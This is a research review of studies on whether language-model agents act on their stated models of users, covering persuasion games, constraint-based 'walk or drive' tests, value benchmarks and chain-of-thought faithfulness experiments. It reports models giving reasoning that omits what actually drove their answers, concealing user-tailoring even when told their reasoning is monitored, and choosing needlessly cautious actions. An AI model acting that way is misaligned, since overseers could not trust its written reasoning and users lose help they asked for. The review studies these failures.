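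In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the hidden condition, it has to find out. The researchers calculated how often a persuader would win by revealing *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ · [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then mentioning both helpful ones. The result peaks at 7.5% when *n* is 6.

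The table compares OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, with human persuaders. It gives the percentage of games each won.

| Target | o3, revealed | o3, hidden | People, revealed | People, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-following bot | 65 | 6 | 22 | 29 |
| People with assigned values | 66 | 51 | 35 | 34 |
| People with their own values | 94 | 43 | 54 | 37 |

Against the bot, o3 was much better than people at acting on a written description of the target, but it failed when it had to get that information itself. This is a different weakness from the one in SimpleToM. In the hidden games, o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts on average, while people asked 6.1 and disclosed 2.5. The bot answers questions truthfully but never volunteers anything, which may have handicapped a model used to cooperative conversation. Moore and colleagues add that weak planning or memory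 could also explain the failure.

With human targets, o3 averaged only 0.4 questions in the hidden games with assigned values, yet it won about half of them. The researchers checked what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts, and found that o3 would have won only 2% of those games. Some people probably volunteered what they wanted, went along with the persuader when two options looked equally good, or responded to rhetoric. As in Horvitz's Excel experiment, people's agreement is poor evidence that the adviser understood them. The human samples are small, at 18 to 62 games per condition, because the researchers had to exclude more than half of all games.

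### Saying it and doing it

Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, tested whether models turn beliefs into coordinated action. Two characters stand in a virtual room with two boxes, and only one of them knows which box holds a reward. The informed character is assigned either to help the other find it or to mislead them, using movement, gaze, facial expression and three brief spoken exchanges. The prompt also specifies whether the informed character reasons about the other's beliefs. An informed competitor who doesn't reason about those beliefs should walk straight to the reward and reveal its location, while one who does should bluff. The researchers ran 50 trials in each of the four conditions and counted how many ended as theory of mind predicts.

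None of the 11 vision-language models, which process images as well as text, succeeded across the conditions, and telling them whether to reason about beliefs made no reliable difference. Most failed to move or look consistently towards either box. InternVL3.5-14B sent clear signals when cooperating, but the other character didn't follow them. In one cooperative trial with Qwen3-VL-8B, the informed character said that the treasure was in the light box. The other character acknowledged this, but its recorded preferences between the boxes stayed at zero, and it finished by stepping towards the dark box.

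PCM-LLM, a hybrid system by the same researchers, scored between 0.70 and 0.92 in the four conditions. Its language model handles dialogue, while a separate program tracks beliefs and selects actions. The division resembles UserHarness, where the belief is an input to the formula for action, so the calculation always includes it. Yan and colleagues don't treat the comparison as like for like. They tested only open models of up to 15 billion parameters, some of which could barely move their character. Training two InternVL models on PCM-LLM's individual actions did not make their signals more coherent.

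In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained models on whole chains from hypothesis to outcome.

1. Partway into a role-played conversation, the model writes two hypotheses about what both sides believe, want or feel, and two possible replies for each.
2. A simulation continues the conversation for up to four turns after each reply.
3. Another model scores how far both sides got towards their goals, from 0 to 10. The researchers keep every hypothesis and reply with an average of at least 9, or the best one if none qualifies.
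4. They fine-tune the model to produce the hypotheses and replies they kept.

They tested the result on Sotopia, a collection of social scenarios, such as one in which two campers have only one blanket. The goal scores below are for its 14 hardest scenarios.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 4.96 | 5.26 | 4.22 |
| Prompted to state mental states first | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 |
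| Trained on replies only | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| Trained on mental states only | 5.42 | 6.30 | 5.06 |
| Trained on both | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 |

Prompting alone helped all three models, raising GPT-5-nano's score from 6.24 to 6.67. On the full set of 90 scenarios, it made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-7B (7.26 to 7.30). The experiment had no control prompt that asked for the same amount of reasoning about something other than the partner, so some of the benefit may come from the extra reasoning.

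In these tests each model also played against a copy of itself, and the score averages both sides. The trained 7B model reached its own goals better than the prompted version with three of the four sizes of untrained partner, and about equally well with the fourth. The trained 3B model did better with only two.

Hwang and colleagues select hypotheses that lead to good outcomes, without checking whether they are true. A false hypothesis about the partner would be kept if the conversation went well. An assistant trained this way could become better at using its user model without becoming more accurate about the user.

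### Where the belief has to reappear

Gu and colleagues compared three ways of getting larger models to use information they already have. Each table cell gives accuracy on behaviour, then on judgement.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| General instruction to consider everyone's mental state | 47.3 / 14.9 | 64.5 / 9.9 | 68.9 / 27.1 |
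| Step by step | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Reminder of the model's own answer | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |

The general instruction in the system prompt helped very little. Step-by-step reasoning helped more, but only when the model happened to consider the right thing. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned carefully about the danger and predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control, but it never considered whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

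The reminder is more specific than the general instruction, and it also sits right next to the question. Position may also matter in the experiments by Saxena and colleagues, where the reminder comes after the story, immediately before the applied question. Their SimToM notes, their belief tracker and the DynToM table all come before the story, so everything the character doesn't know comes between them and the question. This could be one reason those prompts helped less, but they also differ from the reminder in content. Moving the same sentence to different places in the prompt would show whether position matters.

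Until someone does that, the safest design is to restate the relevant hypothesis after the latest tool results and just before the action it should affect. The assistant with the shared folders would write "The user does not know that the budget has moved to Finance" right before choosing a folder for Priya, whereas a profile at the top of a long context is further from that choice. The coding agent in ToM-SWE can get the timing right by calling `consult_tom` when it reaches a decision.

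Restating a belief once may not be enough for every decision that depends on it. With the reminder, GPT-4o predicted behaviour correctly 82.8% of the time but still judged most of the same actions unreasonable. An assistant with the same weakness could send Priya the right folder and then call the user careless for naming the wrong one.

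## Whether stating a user model reduces reliance on surface cues

The main hope for user-modelling scaffolds is that an agent will act on the user's goal once it has written that goal down, even when a surface cue suggests a different action. The cue may be a phrase such as "clean up", or something about the user, such as their name or an anxious tone. An agent that only follows the cue does as well as one that understands the user when the cue and the goal suggest the same action, so telling the two agents apart requires cases where the cue and the goal conflict.

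### Four cases from one inbox

Suppose the email agent can see the user's activity from this week, and this activity is good evidence of the user's goal. Pairing each of two wordings with each of two goals gives four cases.

| Request | This week the user has... | Fitting action | Cue and goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean up my inbox" | unsubscribed from six newsletters | Delete newsletters | Agree |
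| "Clean up my inbox" | starred six client emails | Draft replies | Conflict |
| "Catch up on my inbox" | starred six client emails | Draft replies | Agree |
| "Catch up on my inbox" | unsubscribed from six newsletters | Delete newsletters | Conflict |

The first two rows have the same cue but different goals, so the agent's action should change. Between the second and third rows only the cue changes, so the action should stay the same. Testing only the second row could badly mislead a developer, because an agent that drafts replies regardless of what the user wants would pass every time.

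Let *a* be the agent's average accuracy when cue and goal agree, and *c* its average accuracy when they conflict. Two differences then describe its behaviour:

goal effect = *a* + *c* − 1

cue effect = *a* − *c*

The goal effect is how much more often the agent takes an action when the goal calls for it, with the cue fixed. The cue effect is how much more often the agent takes the action when the cue suggests it, with the goal fixed. An agent that always follows the goal has a goal effect of 1 and a cue effect of 0, and one that always follows the cue has the reverse. Both effects are 0 for the agent that always drafts replies.

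A scaffold also makes the model write more before it acts, and that alone might help. A length-matched control is a comparison prompt that requires as much reasoning as the scaffold, but about something other than the user. For the inbox, the model could instead write an equally long description of the mailbox, sender by sender. The next table uses invented numbers to show why the control matters.

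| Invented example | Cue and goal agree | Cue and goal conflict | Goal effect | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| User-modelling scaffold | 92% | 70% | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Length-matched control | 91% | 68% | 0.59 | 0.23 |

The scaffold adds 20 points in the conflicting cases and nearly halves the cue effect, but the control in the last row adds 18 of those points. Nearly all the gain therefore comes from the extra reasoning. Modelling the user contributes about two points, which a small study could not detect. With 200 separate conflicting cases per prompt, the difference between 70% and 68% has a margin of error of about nine points, though giving every prompt the same cases would narrow it.

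### Walk or drive to the car wash

In a question that spread on social media in February 2026, someone wants to wash their car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance is a surface cue that suggests walking, but the person's goal requires the car to be there.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put a 100-metre version of the car wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 under several system prompts, 20 times each. With no system prompt, the model never recommended driving. With a stored user profile, which included the fact that the car was parked in the driveway, it recommended driving in 6 of 20 runs. Without the profile, but with a prompt that made it write out the situation, task, action and result in order (a framework called STAR), it did so in 17 of 20. The task it wrote down was about getting the car to the car wash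 in all 17 successes and about getting the person there in the three failures.

The task statement is close to a mental-state hypothesis, since it describes what the user is trying to achieve. The experiment also includes something like an accidental control for answer length. A prompt that only gave the model the role of an expert adviser produced longer answers, with a median response time of 7.6 seconds compared with 7.9 for STAR, but the model still recommended walking every time. However, response time is a rough measure of length, and the role prompt did not ask for any reasoning.

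The benefit may disappear in a real assistant, whose prompt usually contains a lot of other material. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in 100 out of 100 trials when STAR was the whole system prompt. When STAR was placed inside two longer production prompts, the model was correct in 0 out of 20 trials with one and 6 out of 20 with the other.

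Both experiments use only one question, in the version where cue and goal conflict, so a model that always answered "drive" to such questions would score 100%. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 100 pairs of scenarios. In one version of each pair, an unstated practical constraint rules out the action that the cue suggests. In the other, a small edit removes the constraint, for example by replacing a couch with a lamp that someone could easily carry. The researchers kept only pairs for which human raters agreed on the best action in both versions. Their measure, selectivity, is the goal effect for a single cue, meaning how much more often a model chooses the cautious action when the constraint applies than when it does not.

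Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly whenever the constraint applied, but it also chose the cautious action in 18% of trials without one. All ten models were unnecessarily cautious more often than they missed a real constraint. Selectivity ranged from 0.41 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.88 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was 0.87 for the raters, whose own ratings were used to select the pairs.

Li and colleagues then added one of three instructions before the question: think step by step, list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed, or break the goal into the steps and resources it needs. The table shows how each instruction changed selectivity.

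| Model | No instruction | Step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.637 | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.610 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.816 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.843 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

Only DeepSeek R1's gain from breaking down the goal was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Models that already did well had little room to improve, but GPT-5.4 still missed the constraint in 8.4% of the trials where one applied, always in scenarios like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. Breaking down the goal reduced this rate by only 0.4 percentage points. Jo's large gain may therefore be specific to one question, one model or the STAR wording.

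The pairs can also show that a prompt only appears to help. On an earlier benchmark without such closely matched pairs, listing conditions had raised GPT-5.4's score by nine points. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. The model was about as accurate as before when the constraint applied, but it often inferred a constraint when there was none. Similarly, an agent told to look beyond the surface request may start drafting replies for a user who really does want the newsletters gone.

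Further measurements on seven open models suggest that the goal is one of several influences on the answer. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded how strongly each model preferred walking. This preference should fall with distance for a trip to a coffee shop, but distance should not matter for the car wash, because walking there is always wrong. The preference fell in much the same way for both trips, and the need to bring the car only lowered it by a roughly constant amount. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer at 100 metres because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

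A language model used to grade such tests can also mark correct answers as wrong. When Li and colleagues told a GPT-5.4 judge about the constraint, it did this to 95 of 96 correct answers in the versions where the constraint did not apply. A judge given only the goal from one version of a user's request could make the same mistake when grading another version.

### When a value and a superficial feature coincide

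The constraints in these scenarios follow from common knowledge about couches and cars. A user's values are harder to infer, because the agent may have only past choices as evidence. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. These doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that infers a preference for the specialty will steer the patient away from a surgeon who explains things well.

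The benchmark creates such coincidences deliberately and then breaks them.

1. The model reads a series of choices by one user. In one case, the user always picks a legal assistant that avoids harm and gives frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and gives few updates.
2. It then has to predict a new choice in which the features have swapped places. One assistant avoids harm but gives few updates, and the other corrects errors and gives frequent updates.
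3. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value (avoiding harm) rather than the superficial feature (frequent updates).

The nine models averaged 30%, and all scored below 50%. The table shows the lowest and highest scorers under the standard prompt, along with GPT-4.1-nano, whose score changed the most. The second prompt asked for a 50-word rationale before the answer. The third told the model to follow the user's underlying values over their shallow preferences.

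| Model | Standard prompt | Rationale first | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| All nine models | 30% | 25% | 33% |

The rationale is short reasoning about what this user would choose, so it is fairly close to a user-modelling prompt. It made models rely more on the superficial feature, and the researchers noticed that the rationales often mentioned that feature. An agent that writes "This user likes frequent updates" has stated a user model, but the statement only restates the surface cue.

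The 30% score doesn't only measure error, because the value and the feature predict the user's behaviour equally well in the choices the model sees. By Bayes' rule, those choices can't favour either one, so the model's prior determines its prediction. This would explain why the score was no higher after 20 or 40 past choices (30%) than after a handful (31%). Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction, and they report no human score on the swapped choices. The result does show that these models tend to follow the feature when the evidence supports both equally. An assistant would do better to write down both hypotheses and ask the patient whether the specialty matters.

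When the researchers told models which value the user held, the models picked the option that reflected it 95% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models have trouble inferring the value. But this second test included no past choices, so nothing suggested that the user also liked frequent updates. Showing a model the past choices together with a correct statement of the value would test whether a correct user model can overcome a misleading pattern. The nine models are also old, and none reasons at length before answering.

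### Reasoning about the person or just reasoning

No known experiment compares a user-modelling scaffold with a control of the same length on cases where a surface cue conflicts with the user's goal. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare prompts about a person with general reasoning prompts, using questions about characters in stories and conversations.

Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, wrote the first sentence of the model's answer and let the model continue. The sentence was either a proposal to think step by step or a proposal to put "ourselves" in a named character's shoes. Each cell gives accuracy on ToMATO, which uses conversations, and then on ToMBench, which uses short stories. The questions concern beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge.

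| Model | Plain question | Step-by-step opening | Character's-shoes opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.5 / 49.3 | 65.1 / 48.1 | 67.6 / 52.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9 / 49.2 | 64.0 / 54.6 | 67.5 / 59.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.4 / 66.0 | 80.0 / 61.3 | 83.1 / 68.0 |

For Llama-3-8B on ToMATO, the general opening accounted for 9.1 of the 12.6 points gained, similar to the invented example. For the other two models, the general opening lowered accuracy, while the opening about the character raised it. The researchers did not match the two kinds of answer for length, but longer reasoning did not consistently go with larger gains. Putting the same sentence about the character in the prompt, instead of at the start of the answer, helped much less and lowered Llama-3-8B's scores.

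Jeon and Lee also compared PICTURE with general reasoning prompts. On ToMi's false-belief questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 83.5% with PICTURE, 55.3% when told to think step by step, and 59.2% when told to make a plan first. On the conversations in another benchmark, FANToM, the scores were 58.1% with PICTURE, 49.1% with the step-by-step prompt, and 44.9% with the planning prompt.

These results are evidence against the idea that any extra reasoning would help as much. But the models are old, and the right answer in these tests is a mental state, so a prompt that mentions mental states directs the model toward it. An assistant has to choose an action, which is what the car-wash pairs test. On those pairs, the prompts about goals did no better than the general prompt.

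### When long reasoning fails

Much of a scaffold's benefit could come from extra reasoning, but two studies from early 2026 seem to disagree on whether extra reasoning helps with questions about other minds.

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models that reason at length before answering with similar models that do not. The reasoning model did worse in every pairing on ToMATO but did better on ToMBench. On Hi-ToM, which tests nested beliefs, DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.9% and the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 scored 69.4%. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM were mostly very long, with a peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

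Hard questions produce both long answers and wrong ones, so a link between length and error does not show that length does harm. A better test is to change the amount of reasoning and keep the questions the same. When the researchers raised o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 83.8% to 69.3%. When they cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens (pieces of words) and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. On ToMATO and ToMBench, o3's effort setting made little difference to its accuracy.

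The length limit on responses may be a simpler explanation for some of this. The researchers capped responses at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English, wherever a model's settings allowed it. The failures cluster near that length, so some of the wrong answers may be responses that hit the limit before they were finished. If so, cutting the reasoning short would help because it leaves space for an answer.

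The study also found that, in their reasoning traces, models often worked backwards from the answer options, looking for a justification for each instead of working out what the character believed. When the researchers removed the options from Hi-ToM, DeepSeek-R1 improved from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B with reasoning from 48.1% to 62.9%. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B got slightly worse.

Their remedy, Think-to-Match, has two stages. The model first reasons about the question without seeing the options, and the program stops it if it writes "wait" too often, a sign that it keeps reconsidering. The model then sees the options and picks the one that best matches its conclusion. This improved accuracy on Hi-ToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, whose questions are more open. In one ToMBench question, the model has to explain why Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang as they watch other children play. Without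 the options, a model answered that the smile might be a signal to go and play in the park, while the closest option was a suggestion to make new friends together.

An email agent also has options, because its tools let it delete, archive or reply. If it sees the tools first, it may look for a hypothesis about the user that justifies using one of them. Writing the hypothesis before seeing the tools could prevent this, but the agent might then settle on a goal that none of its tools can serve. It would do better to keep several hypotheses for the second stage, when it sees the tools.

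### Why reasoning can also make answers steadier

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, rewrote classic false-belief stories with small changes that alter the right answer or make it less obvious. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". He then reads the label, and the question is what he believes is in the box. With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that he believes it contains Nike shoes, following the label over the fact that he had packed the box himself. It corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

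Claude scored 10 out of 14 on the rewritten stories with reasoning on and 7 with it off. It had a perfect score on the standard versions either way. The researchers think reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding a solution it could already reach, but does not give it a new kind of theory of mind. The test was small, and they scored the answers by hand.

Both studies can be right, because they varied different things. de Haan and colleagues changed the wording of short stories and compared some reasoning with none. Gong and colleagues found the largest losses on deeply nested beliefs, when models that already reasoned were made to reason more. A moderate amount of reasoning helped in their study too, where a simple step-by-step prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on Hi-ToM from 66.5% to 72.3%. The answer format also differed. Jake's story has no list of options to work backwards from,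 and Gong and colleagues found that reasoning models do better without one.

The models still relied on some surface cues when they reasoned. All of them did badly on two of the changes, including one in which Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is away. The flower is presumably in plain view when Adu comes back. Claude reasoned through the events in order, called the story a "classic false belief task", and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. The story's resemblance to a theory-of-mind test misled it. An agent whose scaffold always has it look for what the user really means could be misled in a similar way by a request meant literally.

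## Whether the stated user model drives the action or only justifies it

An email agent finds that its user has starred six client emails and writes, "They starred these because they don't want to keep clients waiting." It then drafts replies and writes, "I'm answering the clients because the user wants them answered." The first sentence explains the user's action and the second explains the agent's, and either explanation can be a rationalisation.

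An agent that rationalises its user's behaviour will probably predict the user badly next time, so researchers can test its explanation by checking whether it predicts what the user does. An agent can also rationalise its own behaviour, using a description of the user to justify replies it would have drafted anyway. That description may still be true, so researchers have to change it and see whether the agent's action changes too.

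### Explanations that fit but do not predict

*Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning, the hidden process that led a person from a situation to an action, from rationalisation, an explanation composed by somebody who already knows the action. Many different rationalisations can fit the same action. The paper gives the example of a person who orders orange juice in a café. "I was feeling thirsty" fits the order, but a thirsty person could also have asked for water. "I like orange juice" explains the choice of drink and suggests what the person will order tomorrow.

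Their method, Recon, tests explanations by hiding the action.

1. A language model sees the situation and what the person did. It writes four possible explanations, with instructions not to give the action away.
2. In a separate call, a model sees the situation and one explanation, and guesses what the person did.
3. A judge model compares each guess with the real action for style, intent and values. Recon keeps the explanation that led to the closest guess.

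"I was feeling thirsty" would often lead to a guess of water, so Recon would tend to discard it.

The researchers used the surviving explanations to predict what eight real people would say next: two US Supreme Court justices, two British prime ministers, two podcast hosts and two Reddit users. For each prediction, a model read eight similar moments from the person's past, each with an explanation attached. A judge then compared this prediction with one based on the same moments but with ordinary after-the-fact explanations. Excluding ties, the predictions based on Recon's explanations won 54.7% of comparisons with Qwen3-8B and 53.5% with GPT-5-mini, where 50% would mean no difference.

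These gains are small and depend partly on the judge. The same judge model had both selected the explanations and scored the predictions. When GPT-5.6 Terra scored the Qwen3-8B predictions instead, the win rate fell to 52.1%, and only the Supreme Court data showed a clear advantage. Two human raters were more favourable, giving Recon an average win rate of 60.7% on 100 pairs of GPT-5-mini predictions.

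The explanations do seem to contain information specific to the person. On the Supreme Court data, Recon won 61.3% of comparisons when the past moments came from the person whose words the model was predicting, and 49.0% when they came from someone else. By contrast, the coding files that Huang and colleagues tested worked as well when they contained a stranger's preferences.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a model to write its reasoning and then the action, rewarding it only when the action was close to the real one. Its reasoning won 38.4% of comparisons against ordinary after-the-fact explanations. The reward did not depend on whether another model could use the reasoning. An agent's good actions are therefore weak evidence that its notes describe the user well.

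The researchers caution that an explanation can pass their test without being the user's true reasoning, because Recon only chooses among rationalisations. For example, the café customer may dislike orange juice but drink it on a doctor's advice. The explanation "I like orange juice" would still predict the order correctly every day until the advice changed.

Nobody knows what the justices were thinking, so the researchers could not check the explanations directly. Instead, they replaced the person with GPT-5-mini, whose written reasoning they had. Predictions based on that reasoning were better than predictions based on Qwen3-8B's reconstructions in 56.4% of the 307 comparisons with a winner. But this test assumes that a model's written reasoning is its real reasoning, which is often false.

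### Swapping, paraphrasing and deleting the goal

Suppose the agent has written "The user wants no client left waiting" and is about to draft replies. A researcher can make three kinds of edit without changing the request or the mailbox.

- A swap replaces the goal with a different one, such as "The user wants fewer messages in the inbox".
- A paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes the words, as in "The user doesn't want any clients kept waiting".
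- A deletion removes the sentence.

The researcher must also remove anything the agent wrote after the sentence, because that text may repeat the original goal, and then let the agent continue. A language model can write the paraphrases. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) gives a suitable prompt for rewording the step roughly halfway through a piece of reasoning and returning the rest unchanged.

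Here is an example with invented numbers. The researcher collects 100 mailboxes in which the two goals call for different actions. The agent changes its action in 60 of the 100 swaps and 8 of the 100 paraphrases. The paraphrases show how often it changes course because of wording or chance, so the effect of the meaning is:

60/100 − 8/100 = 0.52

The margin of error is about 11 points if the swaps and paraphrases use separate mailboxes. The stated goal therefore made a difference in roughly half of the cases. In the 40 cases where the swap changed nothing, something else determined the action, perhaps an "urgent" flag on the client messages or a choice the agent had made before stating the goal.

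The researcher should also check what the agent did in the other 60 cases. If it deleted newsletters, it followed the new goal. If it stopped to ask why the goal didn't match the starred emails, it read the new goal but didn't follow it.

Deletion is harder to interpret, because the agent can work out the goal again. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. This can greatly distort a comparison. For the most accurate of the study's 36 models, step-by-step reasoning added 2.7 points when the baseline only asked for a direct answer, and 16.0 points when the baseline forced one. A deletion test therefore has to stop the agent from writing a replacement. Even then, an unchanged action shows only that the agent could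 choose the same action without the sentence.

Swapping in a different user model is also an imperfect test, because it can show that planted text changes an agent's actions without showing that the agent's own text does. The agent may write its own text too late to affect the action, or that text may only describe what it would have done anyway.

### False profiles and stranger's histories

A statement about the user can drive the action whether or not it is true. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) inverted the preference in a user's profile, so that someone who favoured A was described as favouring B. In 94.8% of cases, the response flipped to match the false profile. However, they tested only cases where the model had already leaned towards the user's view, so the rate would probably be lower for ordinary questions.

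*The Personalization Mirage* (2026), which examines whether stored profiles are faithful to what users have revealed, reports that models make up user attributes. It also reports that the models most capable of accumulating information almost never revise their earlier inferences. An invented preference could therefore keep steering an agent's answers for a long time.

Other swaps have had much less effect. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave a model records of a user's past behaviour for six tasks, such as predicting film tags or writing headlines in the user's style. They then replaced the records with another person's, which scored 98.0 on an index where the user's own records scored 100. When they replaced individual records with a stranger's records on similar subjects, the score was 99.1.

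The model's predictions still depended on whose records it had. The user's own records raised the log-probability of the correct response by 0.041 per token compared with no records, while the stranger's raised it by only 0.005. Swapping in the stranger's records therefore removed most of the benefit, which was small to begin with.

Relevance probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. A profile that includes which side the user favours nearly determines the answer to a question about the two sides, whereas a list of old film tags is only weak evidence of the next tag. A swap test on an email agent would similarly give a higher figure for "The user wants the newsletters deleted" than for "The user likes a tidy desk".

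A profile can also change how an agent treats the user more than what it achieves. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers for different kinds of people, showing GPT-6 Astra the user's profile raised satisfaction by 0.34 points. On tasks that required an action, the profile changed the outcome in only 10 of 144 cases. The agent may have acted differently in other cases and still reached the same outcome.

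### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models rationalised biased answers in their written reasoning without mentioning what had biased them. Jia and Mu (2026) summarise later studies in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. Lanham and colleagues (2023) removed reasoning steps to see whether models needed them. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that when models trained to reason relied on a hint, they said so less than 20% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without a planted hint.

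More recently, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested hints about the user in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each question came with evidence of the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. This evidence was a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browser history. Across these conditions, 43% to 58% of answers matched the user's preference.

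The researchers then checked whether the reasoning behind those matching answers recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. Every model recorded this less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. The first gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close that gap. Some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, with no decision to record, but that is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

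An email agent gets most of its evidence about the user from raw tool output, the kind of evidence from which these models recorded the least. Its answer may depend on a belief that is in its implicit user model but missing from the written one. A swap test would miss this because the researcher can only swap beliefs that the agent has written down.

### Steps the model does not follow

Jia and Mu tested the opposite problem, where a model writes a step and then ignores it. They took reasoning that had led Gemma-2-9B to a correct answer, put an error into one step, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The model could follow the error to a wrong answer, point it out and correct it, or carry on as if it weren't there.

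| Questions | Accuracy without interference | Continuations that followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The mathematics errors were changed numbers or operations, while the other errors were false statements in words, so the rows aren't fully comparable. But difficulty seems to matter more than the type of error. With numerical errors alone, the rate reached 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. Gemma-2-9B is an old model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained specifically to reason, followed errors less often.

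If the same pattern holds for statements about users, an agent will tend to ignore its user model when a request is easy and depend on it when a request is hard. It would then be most likely to act on a false hypothesis when it is least able to notice the mistake.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from their activations well before the text revealed them, especially on easy questions that mainly required recall. On difficult questions, they found more evidence that the models were still working out the answer while writing.

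In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off models' reasoning after each sentence and forced an answer. They looked only at cases where reasoning had helped. Typically, a single sentence moved the model to its final answer, and the rest of the reasoning barely affected that answer. This sentence came 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, depending on the test, and 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma 4 26B's. The researchers then altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the sentence that settled the answer, and in 95% when they came after it.

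A user model that the agent writes after settling on an action can only justify that action. Restating a hypothesis just before acting, as advised, may help with the explicit-to-applied gap, but it could come too late if the agent has already decided. The developer could instead pass the hypothesis and the latest tool results to a fresh call that hasn't seen the earlier deliberation.

### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

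*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how stated beliefs relate to actions in a grid world where the best move can be calculated. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose one of four moves. The researchers could interrupt the reasoning and make the model choose immediately, which showed which move it would choose at that point.

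Changing the model's reasoning text had a large effect on its choice of move. In one experiment, the model received a grid along with the beginning of its reasoning about a different situation, in which it had chosen a different move. On average, it gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the borrowed reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen for the grid it was given.

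In another, they added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The table shows how often the model switched to that move, by how strongly it had favoured its original move.

| Probability of the original move before the edit | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or higher | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. Like the paraphrases in the inbox example, it showed how often any edit at all would change the action.

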